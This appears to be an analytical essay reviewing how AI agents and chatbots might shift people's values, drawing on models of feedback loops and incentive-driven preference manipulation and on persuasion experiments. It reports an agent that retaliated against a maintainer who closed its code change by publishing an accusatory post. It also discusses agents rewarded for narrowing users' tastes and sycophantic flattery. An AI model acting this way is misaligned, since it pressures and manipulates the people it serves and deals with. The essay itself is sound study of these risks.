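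Hopster and colleagues conclude that technology can play several roles in such changes. It can open new courses of action, change what people gain or lose by acting, unsettle an established norm, entrench a new one, or serve as a tool for campaigners and their opponents. It was never the only cause, and they reject the view that a society's technology determines its morality.

A sceptic could argue that ideas, institutions and economics caused most of these changes in moral views. The history of the pill gives this argument considerable support. Historians also credit growing individualism and women's entry into the workforce, birth rates had already been falling for decades, and observers were speaking of a sexual revolution in the 1920s. Sanger's moral aims also came before the pill and helped to create it. Still, it is hard to see how sex could have been separated from pregnancy so widely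 without some kind of reliable contraception. The ventilator was more indispensable, but its role was more limited. Without it, almost nobody with a dead brain would have had a beating heart for long enough to raise the question of whether they were dead, but it was committees, courts and legislatures that decided the answer.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hopster and colleagues deliberately picked episodes in which technology seemed at first sight to matter, and Nickel and colleagues picked theirs partly because others had already discussed them. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for finding mechanisms, but it cannot show how often a new technology changes what people value. A researcher who studies only technologies that changed values will find an effect every time, whether five in a hundred technologies have that effect or fifty.

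An estimate would also require examples of technologies that did not change values, and of moral changes that needed no new technology. Carmakers' software for cheating emissions tests may be an example of the first kind, since it caused widespread indignation but left hardly anyone unsure whether cheating was wrong. The abolition of slavery was a radical moral change that may belong to the second. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks it became feasible because wage labour was an alternative, and wage labour is an institution rather than a technology. The plough study, the only one here to compare societies that adopted a technology with societies that did not, found a small effect. This is suggestive, but the study measured the effect many centuries after adoption.

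Historical case studies probably overstate how much technology typically changes moral views, but not necessarily how often. Historians choose episodes that left a record of lawsuits, sermons and surveys, so the case studies would miss a slight change in what people cared about if nobody argued over it.

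## How an autonomous agent can shift values without anyone intending it

All six of Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms could apply to an autonomous agent, as they do to the smartphone. An agent also creates a feedback loop. It builds a model of the user, acts on that model, and so changes the circumstances from which it learns next. As a woman writes fewer letters, the letter-writing agent takes on more of them, which leaves her even fewer to write.

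At least six channels could turn this loop, or some part of it, into a change of values. Researchers have observed some of the causal steps in these channels in people, modelled others in equations or simulations, and only conjectured the rest. The evidence is nearly always weakest for the last step, from changed behaviour to changed values.

### Delegation removes the practice behind a value

The woman's letters took effort, and part of that effort was thinking about the friend who would read them. Once she hands the letters over to the agent, she gets out of practice at writing them and has fewer occasions to think about her friend in that way. Writing a letter then feels harder, and she comes to like it less and eventually to think it less worth doing.

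The middle of this chain has some support. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a causal framework in which behaviour, ability and surroundings all shape preference. They cite research showing that people on average prefer activities they find easier, and that people often do something before they develop a preference for it. But they define preference as any sense of liking or disliking, which is much broader than a value.

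The first step is uncertain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares relying on a language model to relying on satellite navigation, and calls it an open empirical question whether reduced practice leads to lasting loss of skill. Philosophers call the moral version of this loss moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to notice what a situation requires of them because a machine now handles such situations. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews.

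Agents might make the problem worse than earlier tools did. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the "paradox of automation", an idea from the 1980s that when a machine takes over routine work, people handle only the difficult cases and have less practice for them. The woman might write only the hardest letter herself, to a friend whose child has died, after years of not writing any.

People sometimes foresee what they would lose by delegating. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that decisions about delegating to agents depended partly on the value of doing an activity oneself, as well as on the benefits and risks of automating it. This protects activities whose value is obvious in advance, such as cooking for someone who enjoys it, but it probably doesn't protect chores well, even when a chore was sustaining something else.

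The channel as a whole is conjecture, and so is its direction. The woman might spend the time she saves visiting her friends, and come to value them more.

### Defaults and framings settle what a person considers

People give agents loose instructions, and the agents have to fill in the rest. Suppose a man asks his agent to arrange a family holiday. It ranks the options by cost and travelling time, and shows him three. None of them passes through the town where his aunt lives, because nobody told the agent about her. He picks one, and the agent records a preference for cheap, quick trips. Next year's options fit that record even better. After several such years, he may no longer think of visiting relatives as part of what a holiday is for.

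*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes part of this as implicit value transmission. Language models favour some outcomes over others because of their training and their developers' decisions. A user who takes the output for neutral information may bring those priorities into his own decisions without noticing. Asking him to approve each step doesn't necessarily help, since a person who has to approve many things quickly may endorse whatever the machine proposes.

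An agent that books a trip for someone has acted on its framing of the choice before that person sees it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) studied people using OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate on their own computers and across the internet. It found that whether users could protect something they valued depended on when they could set the relevant condition. Users changed such conditions between runs and kept using the software.

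That evidence shows a limit on people's control over an agent and a way to recover that control, but it doesn't show a change in values. Slanted writing assistants have shifted people's stated opinions in experiments, which gives the framing step some direct support. For the holiday example to show a change in values, the shift would also have to last and spread beyond holidays. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also concede that most studies record what people intend or report, and do not yet establish that people widely substitute AI output for their own judgement in important decisions.

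### The user model comes back to the user

An assistant that has learned what someone values will write drafts and make suggestions that reflect those values, even if hers have since changed. If she finds the drafts and suggestions convincing, they pull her back towards the values she used to hold.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* puts this into two equations. Let *V* be the user's value and *M* the assistant's estimate of it. At each step,

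next *M* = (1 − λ)*M* + λ*V*

next *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + other influences.

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, and α is how strongly it influences the user. The other influences are her friends, her experience of the world and random variation. Suppose the weight the woman gives solitude fell from 0.8 to 0.4 after a bereavement, but her assistant's estimate is still 0.8. With λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and leaving out the other influences, the estimate falls to 0.78 while her own value rises to 0.44. The gap between them narrows mostly because her value has changed.

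The model also produces "trust traps." In the model, the chance that someone uses the assistant depends on how closely *M* matches *V*, not on whether either suits the person's circumstances. A user and an assistant that agree can therefore go on agreeing even as *M* and *V* both become less suited to those circumstances. If the woman would be happier with more company, the close match gives neither her nor the assistant a reason to find out.

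All of this comes from equations that assume the pull towards *M*, so it is not evidence that the pull exists. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of people who helped to design their own preference agents, makes the assumption somewhat more plausible. Participants wanted an agent that represented their interests rather than, say, an energy supplier's. The study reports that personalising the agent made it appear to do so, although its training data and its developers' decisions still guided it in important ways. It warns that users may question such an agent's advice less, and may look less closely at the reasons for what it does on their behalf. An agent could therefore influence people who believe it represents them, even where it misrepresents them.

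### Some objectives reward changing the user

In the channels described so far, the change in people's values is a by-product. But an agent's score may also improve *because* people's values change, and training can then favour behaviour that changes them.

Suppose an agent proposes an activity to a woman on each of 100 free evenings, and its developer scores it by how many proposals she accepts. Her tastes are varied. If the agent serves all of them, she accepts 60% of its proposals. If it keeps proposing the same few activities, she accepts only 50% over the first 10 evenings, but by then her tastes have narrowed, and she accepts 80% over the remaining 90.

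| Strategy | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–100 | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve varied tastes | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Narrow her tastes | 5 | 72 | 77 |

A learner that looks only one round ahead does not narrow its proposals, because people accept varied proposals 60% of the time and narrow ones only 50% of the time at first. A learner that counts all 100 rounds gets more acceptances by narrowing. Over *n* rounds (at least 10), the expected number of acceptances is 5 + 0.8(*n* − 10) with narrowing and 0.6*n* with variety, so the two are equal at 15 rounds and narrowing is ahead from the sixteenth. The developer asked only for proposals that people accept, and may never have thought about their tastes.

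Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of the inputs it receives. This can happen because individual users change or because the users who are hard to predict leave. Both can raise a company's acceptance rate, but only the first could involve a change in anyone's values. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own input data by making drivers brake.

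Krueger and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together when they talk about incentives:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that would not.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does it.

In the example, narrowing yields 77 rather than 60, so the incentive to narrow exists whichever learner the developer uses. Only the learner that optimizes over all 100 rounds, rather than just the next one, can detect it. Even that learner might not narrow, because it would have to continue through ten poor evenings before finding the gain.

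Hiding an incentive from a learner can be difficult. In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so constant defection yields −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. Learners trained to count only the current round almost always defected, as intended. But they often cooperated when trained in large populations with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still counted only a single round, but selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier moves. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the same test in three of five runs without any selection.

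The researchers also simulated a news service. Selection made the recommender more accurate and readers' interests drift faster and further. They had built the simulation so that showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, so the result is not evidence that real news does this. But the drift grew when the training method changed, even though the performance measure stayed the same.

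A company could do something similar by accident. Its agent might look only one proposal ahead, but if managers keep whichever version has the most subscribers after a year, they are selecting for effects over the whole year. This is conjecture, but plausible.

#### Predictions that change their target

Performative prediction is a closely related idea. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines it as prediction that influences or causes the outcome it is about, and describes a cycle in which a deployed model changes people's behaviour and developers then retrain it on the result. Ordinary machine learning looks for a predictor θ with the lowest average error over a fixed population *D*. If the predictor influences people, the population becomes *D*(θ), and the quantity to keep low is the performative risk:

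PR(θ) = the average error of θ over *D*(θ).

Since θ now appears twice, the predictor can reduce the error either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose the woman spends half her free evenings at home and half with friends, in no particular pattern. An agent that predicts where she will spend each evening will be right only half the time on average. But if the agent also makes her plans, and always predicting "home" leads her to stay home on 90% of evenings, that prediction becomes 90% accurate. Developers who retrain the agent on those evenings will find the prediction confirmed.

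Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can presumably fail because drivers avoid the road with the predicted jam. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a forecast can sometimes account for its own influence. Perdomo (2025) goes further in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions affect people, but that such predictions are often undesirable. An agent's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't influenced its user.

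An agent scored on whether people accept its proposals does better when they are easy to please, which doesn't necessarily make them more predictable. A woman who would happily do anything would give the agent an ideal score, though nobody could predict what she would choose for herself. Short-sighted learners aren't necessarily safe, because an agent that looks only one round ahead will still narrow her tastes if the proposal most likely to succeed tonight happens to have that side effect.

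#### Whose preferences count in the total

Most of the 77 acceptances come after the agent has changed the woman's tastes. With her original tastes, she would have accepted the narrow proposals 50% of the time throughout. By that standard, narrowing scores 50 and variety scores 60, which reverses the ranking.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes such cases, in which the same event can score differently depending on the person's preferences at the time. It shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence on those preferences. It also compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Scoring everything by the woman's original tastes would stop the agent from narrowing them, but it would also penalize the agent for any new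 interest she was glad to have found.

The evidence for the incentive channel comes from modelling. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train a simulated recommender to maximise long-term engagement. The recommender drove simulated users' preferences "to one spot". The claim that personal agents in real use shift anyone's values this way remains a conjecture.

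### Agents bring norms to people who never chose them

An agent treats certain things as normal when it deals with people. Those people have to respond somehow, and if they meet enough agents like this, they may start to share the agents' expectations or define themselves in opposition to them. They can't change the agents' settings and often don't know who can.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. The project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and "gatekeeping", as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

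In its post, the agent pressed Shambaugh to accept, roughly, that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Matplotlib's volunteers were also protecting a chance for beginners to learn, having marked that task as a starter project for new programmers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, especially when they reached the story through a link to its post, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

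It is unclear how autonomous the agent was. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, he said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, but nobody seems to have verified this. If he is telling the truth, the agent published an argument about who belongs in open-source software that no person had decided to make.

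Here, people observed an agent pressing a norm on an outsider and bystanders taking up its argument. Nobody knows what the commenters believed beforehand, and some of them surely already shared the agent's view of code. A change in values would look more like maintainers gradually ceasing to think they owe beginners anything, though this is conjecture.

Agents may also be worse than chatbots at recognising the norms they are breaking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test of language models' sensitivity to cultural and social norms in online shopping and discussion forums. The models did much better when they were not acting as agents. As agents, they showed awareness of the relevant norms less than 10% of the time and violated them more than 40% of the time.

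### Agents settle conventions among themselves

When agents deal mostly with other agents, they may settle on conventions that no one designed. Suppose scheduling agents in a town come to answer every invitation within seconds and decline without giving a reason. People who still write their own replies seem slow and long-winded by comparison, and some start replying as the agents do. Their children grow up thinking that giving a reason for declining imposes on the other person.

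*Agentic Large Language Models* reports studies in which language models spontaneously developed shared conventions through local exchanges, and in which a committed minority of models overturned an established convention. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes two incidents from 2026 in which groups of deployed agents developed their own norms.

A group's values can also become skewed in a way that is hard to see in individual members. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated characters assigned values and had language models play them through repeated conversations. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of characters drifted with the most stable model and 6.4% with the least stable. Yet the values of the population as a whole moved away from the assigned ones. The researchers used each character's first two conversations as the baseline for drift, so any distortion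 already present by then would not have counted. They do not claim that the simulated characters change as people do.

It is conjecture that people would adapt to such conventions, but there is a model of how agents acting for people could change a population's values without changing anyone's mind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) considers a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other person will. They meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each person 3, mutual defection pays each person 1, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves her with 0. If a conditional cooperator also gets satisfaction worth 4 from mutual cooperation, she will cooperate only when she thinks the chance that the other person will is at least one in three. If fewer than a third of the population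 are conditional cooperators, and nobody can tell who they are, everyone defects and earns 1.

If people can now use a "moral" agent that visibly cannot defect, other cooperators can safely cooperate with it, so some cooperation returns. But a selfish person earns 5 against such an agent, while a cooperator earns 3, and the agent's owner gets nothing from the selfish person. The model assumes that types that earn more become more common, so cooperators become rarer. Eventually too few remain for the moral agent to be worth using, and people abandon it.

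The result depends on people being unable to refuse an interaction. If they can refuse to deal with anyone whose agent is free to defect, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt the moral agent and earn the same, so selection against cooperators stops. Other equilibria still favour the selfish. In those cases, a product built to help people cooperate makes the population more selfish, although Ao and Wu stress that no individual in their model becomes more selfish.

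### Books, employers and friends

One could reply that people have always shaped one another's values without intending to. A novel can change what a reader wants from marriage. Employers teach their staff to care about punctuality or promotion. Friends even act on something like a user model. Someone who believes his friend hates parties stops inviting her, and she goes to fewer parties.

The reply is right that influence on values is neither new nor bad in itself. It also shows that learning about people and then changing them doesn't make agents special, since friends do both. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno look for the difference in accountability. People who rely on a doctor or lawyer usually do so only in part, can dispute the advice, and have some recourse if the professional is negligent. Reliance on a language model, they argue, may become total, and the model's reasoning is opaque.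 This contrast is fair, but it fits doctors much better than novels or friends, since people have no legal recourse against a friend who gives bad advice.

A stronger difference is that friends' influences partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people each take advice from a different friend, and each friend randomly pushes one unit towards writing letters or one unit away from it. The average push across the town will typically be about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 units. If all 10,000 instead use one agent that pushes everyone one unit in the same direction, the average push is one unit. Real friends are less independent, since they share churches and fashions, and agents that personalise heavily may push people in less uniform directions. But the gap is a hundredfold, so it would remain even after large corrections for these effects.

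Newspapers and television also push a whole town in one direction, but they give everyone the same thing and can't adjust it for the person who is about to disagree. An agent can tailor a common slant to each person and act on it in that person's correspondence, shopping and calendar at once. Employers are the closest comparison to agents, because they have objectives, watch how people respond and keep the staff who suit them. Anyone who thinks employers have sometimes changed people's values for the worse therefore has a reason to worry about agents too. But the effect depends greatly on what the agent replaces. For example, a man who asks an agent about his career instead of asking his boss may end up with values that are more his own.

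## What experiments on people have found

Experiments on people have tested a few steps in these channels, mostly early ones such as how a machine's framing affects what a person says next. Nearly all of these experiments used chatbots or writing assistants.

The experiments differ in whether anyone chose the direction of the influence. A chatbot that a campaign sets up to win votes exerts directed influence, while an agent set up to write letters that leaves its owner caring less about friendship exerts undirected influence. Experiments on directed influence show how much a machine can influence people when someone intends it to, but that person has already foreseen the effect. Evidence about unforeseen effects therefore has to come mainly from undirected influence, which researchers have studied less.

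### Undirected influence

*Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closest to a direct test. In its experiment, a short conversation shifted people's stated priorities until the next task. The researchers preregistered the experiment, putting their questions and outcomes on record in advance, and randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to four groups of 50.

All participants completed three rounds. In each, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each request involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to other people. One came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. Another came from a 23-year-old man who had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on the rent he paid them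 and on his care for a disabled sibling.

The groups differed only in the second round. Three of them discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the model to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything, and their prompt did not name any values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the request. In the third round, everyone worked on a new request without AI.

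The questionnaire was a revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read short descriptions of a person and rate each from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). It has 57 descriptions, and participants rated a different 19 in each round. Someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating before calculating a score:

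personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, self-transcendence covers concern for others, and conservation covers security, tradition and conformity. Each multiplier is the number of descriptions behind its component. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values.

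All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.47 and −0.29. After the conversation, personal focus rose relative to the reading group by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). Effects of this size would move someone from the middle of the initial distribution to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. One task later, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08.

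Participants gave more weight to success but did not report much less concern for others, so the shift does not mean they became more selfish. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group, but before the researchers subtracted the averages, ratings of self-transcendence had barely changed.

The researchers suggest that the three models share a lean towards the priorities of Western, educated and rich societies, which previous audits had found in their output. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The conversation groups also spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with 9 for the reading group, so extra thinking might have produced some of the shift. Nobody in the experiment talked to a person, so we can't rule out that a friend who asked "what are the main things worth weighing here?" would have had the same effect.

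The evidence that the shift faded is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. With 50 people in each group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so a remaining shift of 0.1 or 0.2 could have gone unnoticed. The gap also narrowed partly because scores in the reading group rose by 0.11 between the second and third rounds, while those in the conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27.

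In the third round, but not clearly before it, people who had talked with a model varied less than the reading group in how sharply they ranked some values above others. There was no detectable difference in how much the groups varied in which values they put first. About half of the difference in sharpness arose because the reading group had become more varied, and it is hard to say what this difference means.

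The shift was too brief to count as a value change, but it could still matter if someone made a lasting decision during those ten minutes. A person who took the job in another city could still be living there long after her priorities had moved back. However, the participants were advising strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people decide for themselves.

There were also few signs of which participants had shifted. Seven ratings of the AI, including its likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant. Participants' advice resembled their own model's response more than the response the same model gave someone else about the same request, but those who borrowed more from their model did not shift more.

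Other undirected effects concern judgements or style rather than values. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them an algorithm's answer. Participants changed their minds on about 33% of the trials in which the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of those in which it agreed. The algorithm had learned from slightly biased human answers and become biased itself, and repeated contact with it made people more biased. The experiment observed in people the same feedback loop that causes concern about user models, although it tested judgements of faces rather than values.

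Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha published an experiment in 2025 in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, although nobody had told the model to do that. The experiment doesn't show that the participants' values changed, but people who describe a festival or a meal for an imagined American may leave out some of what they value in it.

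Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, reduced people's prosocial intentions and made them more dependent on it. A developer who wants users to enjoy the product could cause both effects without intending either.

#### Effects on readers

An undirected effect can also reach people who aren't using the system. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs, without knowing which were written with AI, and inferred what the writers were like. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more socially privileged when they had AI help. A further group of 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more,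 and AI writing that distorted more also persuaded them more.

The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Röttger and colleagues then used their data to train reward models, which score text for quality. Using these models reduced the distortions that people objected to, but users accepted the resulting text less often. A company that measures success by acceptance would therefore have a reason to keep the distortions, just as the agent in the earlier example had a reason to narrow its user's tastes.

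These results suggest that the friends of the woman with the letter-writing agent would trust her more and think her warmer and more capable than she is. That is not in itself a change in what they value. Their disappointment when they next meet her might matter more, but the experiment did not include such a meeting.

### Directed influence through suggestions

In most experiments on writing assistants, researchers deliberately gave the assistant a slant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and so did their answers to a later survey of their own attitudes.

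A larger study has since repeated the finding. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Suggestions that appeared as people typed changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

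*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the preprint of the same study, reports that the additional information in the suggestions, such as good arguments, did not fully account for their influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a further explanation, based on observing how people write with a slanted assistant. Writers begin to evaluate and elaborate on what the assistant suggests instead of searching their memories for something to say. Even when they reject a suggestion, they may keep thinking about its subject.

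The researchers chose the slant in these experiments, so the influence was deliberate, but how writers respond doesn't seem to depend on that choice. A model that leans one way because of its training data would offer the same kind of suggestions, and *Reactive Writers* makes the same point about biases that are only implicit. Slanted assistants are therefore better evidence about unintended influence than chatbots designed to persuade.

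Experiments with writing assistants are weaker evidence about autonomous agents. A writing assistant influences people while they compose a text, and people tend to come to believe what they have just written. When an agent answers the mail by itself, its owner composes nothing, and so might be less exposed to this influence than someone who accepts suggestions one by one. The people who receive the mail would be just as exposed as before.

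#### Whether warnings help

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned the writers about the bias both before and after the task and that "nothing helped".

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that gave wrong recommendations for certain samples, and then classified more samples without it. Those who had been warned about AI error took on less of the AI's bias, measured by how often they kept making its mistakes when working alone.

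The two results are compatible. A tissue sample has a correct classification, so a warned participant can look at it again and compare. Someone writing about the death penalty has no correct answer to check against, and a suggestion that has changed what she thinks about won't look like an error. If this explains the different results, warnings should be least useful against influence on people's values. No one has tested this by comparing the two tasks in a single experiment.

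### Directed influence through argument

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about how long the effects last, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 54 young adults in Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Participants rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. About two weeks later, 47 of the remaining 53 participants completed a follow-up.

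For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case with the participant and tried to change their rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| Ratings of immorality | First | After five minutes | After two weeks |
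|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The ratings targeted for persuasion moved in the intended direction and stayed there, while the others hardly moved. This looks like lasting persuasion, but the study's design makes it hard to be sure.

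The trouble is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a woman's settled view of a scenario is 6, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 4 or 8. If she answers 8, the chatbot argues for leniency, and her next answer will average 6, a fall of two points. If she answers 4, the chatbot argues for strictness, and her next answer will again average 6, a rise of two points. The chatbot appears to have persuaded her both times, even if its arguments had no effect.

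The neutral scenarios in the table can't rule this out. They mix high first ratings with low ones, so the falls and rises would largely cancel out in the average.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement by splitting the neutral scenarios by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5. Over the first five minutes, ratings changed for the persuasion scenarios but not for the matched neutral ones. The evidence for a difference was fairly strong for strictness (*p* = 0.008) and marginal for leniency (*p* = 0.045), where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot therefore probably had some immediate persuasive effect.

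The check is much less convincing for the two weeks that followed. The high neutral ratings fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. In the supplement, Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the neutral ratings may have fallen as far in two weeks as the persuaded ratings had in five minutes, in which case the chatbot would have made no difference by the end. Testing this requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in both groups, a comparison Teng and colleagues do not report. They also describe the effect as growing stronger over time, although the ratings after five minutes and after two weeks did not differ significantly.

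The second problem doesn't depend on ratings fluctuating. The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale unless their first rating was exactly 5. Any thoughtful discussion of a case, with a chatbot or anyone else, might moderate an extreme rating by raising considerations on the other side. The neutral chats were about pets, so they don't show how an undirected discussion of the scenario would have affected ratings. A coin toss to choose the chatbot's direction, whatever the first rating, would have solved both problems.

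The title refers to moral values, but the participants rated the same eight scenarios each time. By the standard in the example of Jane and her four slices of bread, their ratings are single moral judgements. A change in values should also affect judgements of new scenarios about favouritism or cruelty. Even on the closely related question of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, the chatbot's overall effect was modest at first and, two weeks later, indistinguishable from that of the neutral chat.

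It is also unclear whether the participants were unaware of the persuasion. The researchers infer that they were because they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like someone even when they notice that he is trying to persuade them.

#### Limits on persuasion

Appeals to people's values can also push them away from the position being argued for. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people whether the United States should spend more or less on defence. Three chatbots gave the same facts, but one was neutral and the other two appealed to values such as pacifism or fiscal responsibility to argue for lower or higher spending. Among the 336 people in the analysis, preferences moved in the direction each of these two argued for. But a third of conservatives resisted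 the chatbot that argued for cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, hardening their original positions.

Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people for this experiment but left out 178 who lost their connection, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked what they were hearing were more likely to give up, the chatbots would look more persuasive than they were, and the backfire would look rarer.

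Backfire complicates the earlier comparison between 10,000 different friends and one agent that pushes everybody the same way. If the agent pushes 10,000 people towards some value, and two thirds move one unit towards it while a third move one unit away, the average shift is a third of a unit towards it. The town would also become more divided.

People are also harder to persuade when they are suspicious. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. People have much less reason to be suspicious of an agent that is only booking their holiday.

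Chatbots can still have strong effects when they are used deliberately to persuade. In a large 2025 experiment, summarised by Wise and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting a model to give a lot of information worked best. Some effects lasted for weeks, and the more persuasive models could be less accurate.

Stated values can also change for weeks after a deliberate attempt to change them, even without AI. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites a 30-minute exercise that Arieli, Grant and Sagiv designed to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later. Brevity alone therefore doesn't explain why the effect of an undirected conversation faded quickly. It may have faded because nobody asked the participants to think about their values, or because they had no reason to return to the subject.

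### Agents, years, bystanders and conduct

No system in these experiments acted on a person's behalf for any length of time. This matters most for the delegation channel, which begins when someone stops doing something herself, because no participant had to stop writing to friends. An experimenter could give half of a group of volunteers a letter-writing agent for six months, then take it away for a month and see who goes back to writing. That would be expensive but not especially difficult, and we would learn more about the woman's case from it than from another experiment with a ten-minute conversation.

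Longer trials of chatbots exist. Fang and colleagues ran a longitudinal randomised trial of extended chatbot use in 2025, but they studied its psychosocial effects rather than changes in what people value. Null results are also harder to find, because researchers and journals have less reason to publish them. The most informative ones here come from studies that also reported an effect, such as the third round of the experiment with 200 adults.

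Detecting small lasting effects would require far larger samples. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. An effect of 0.4, about the size of the temporary shift, requires 100 people per group. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600, and one of 0.05 requires 6,400. Even an agent that moved a whole country's priorities by 0.05 standard deviations would look harmless in every experiment on values described above.

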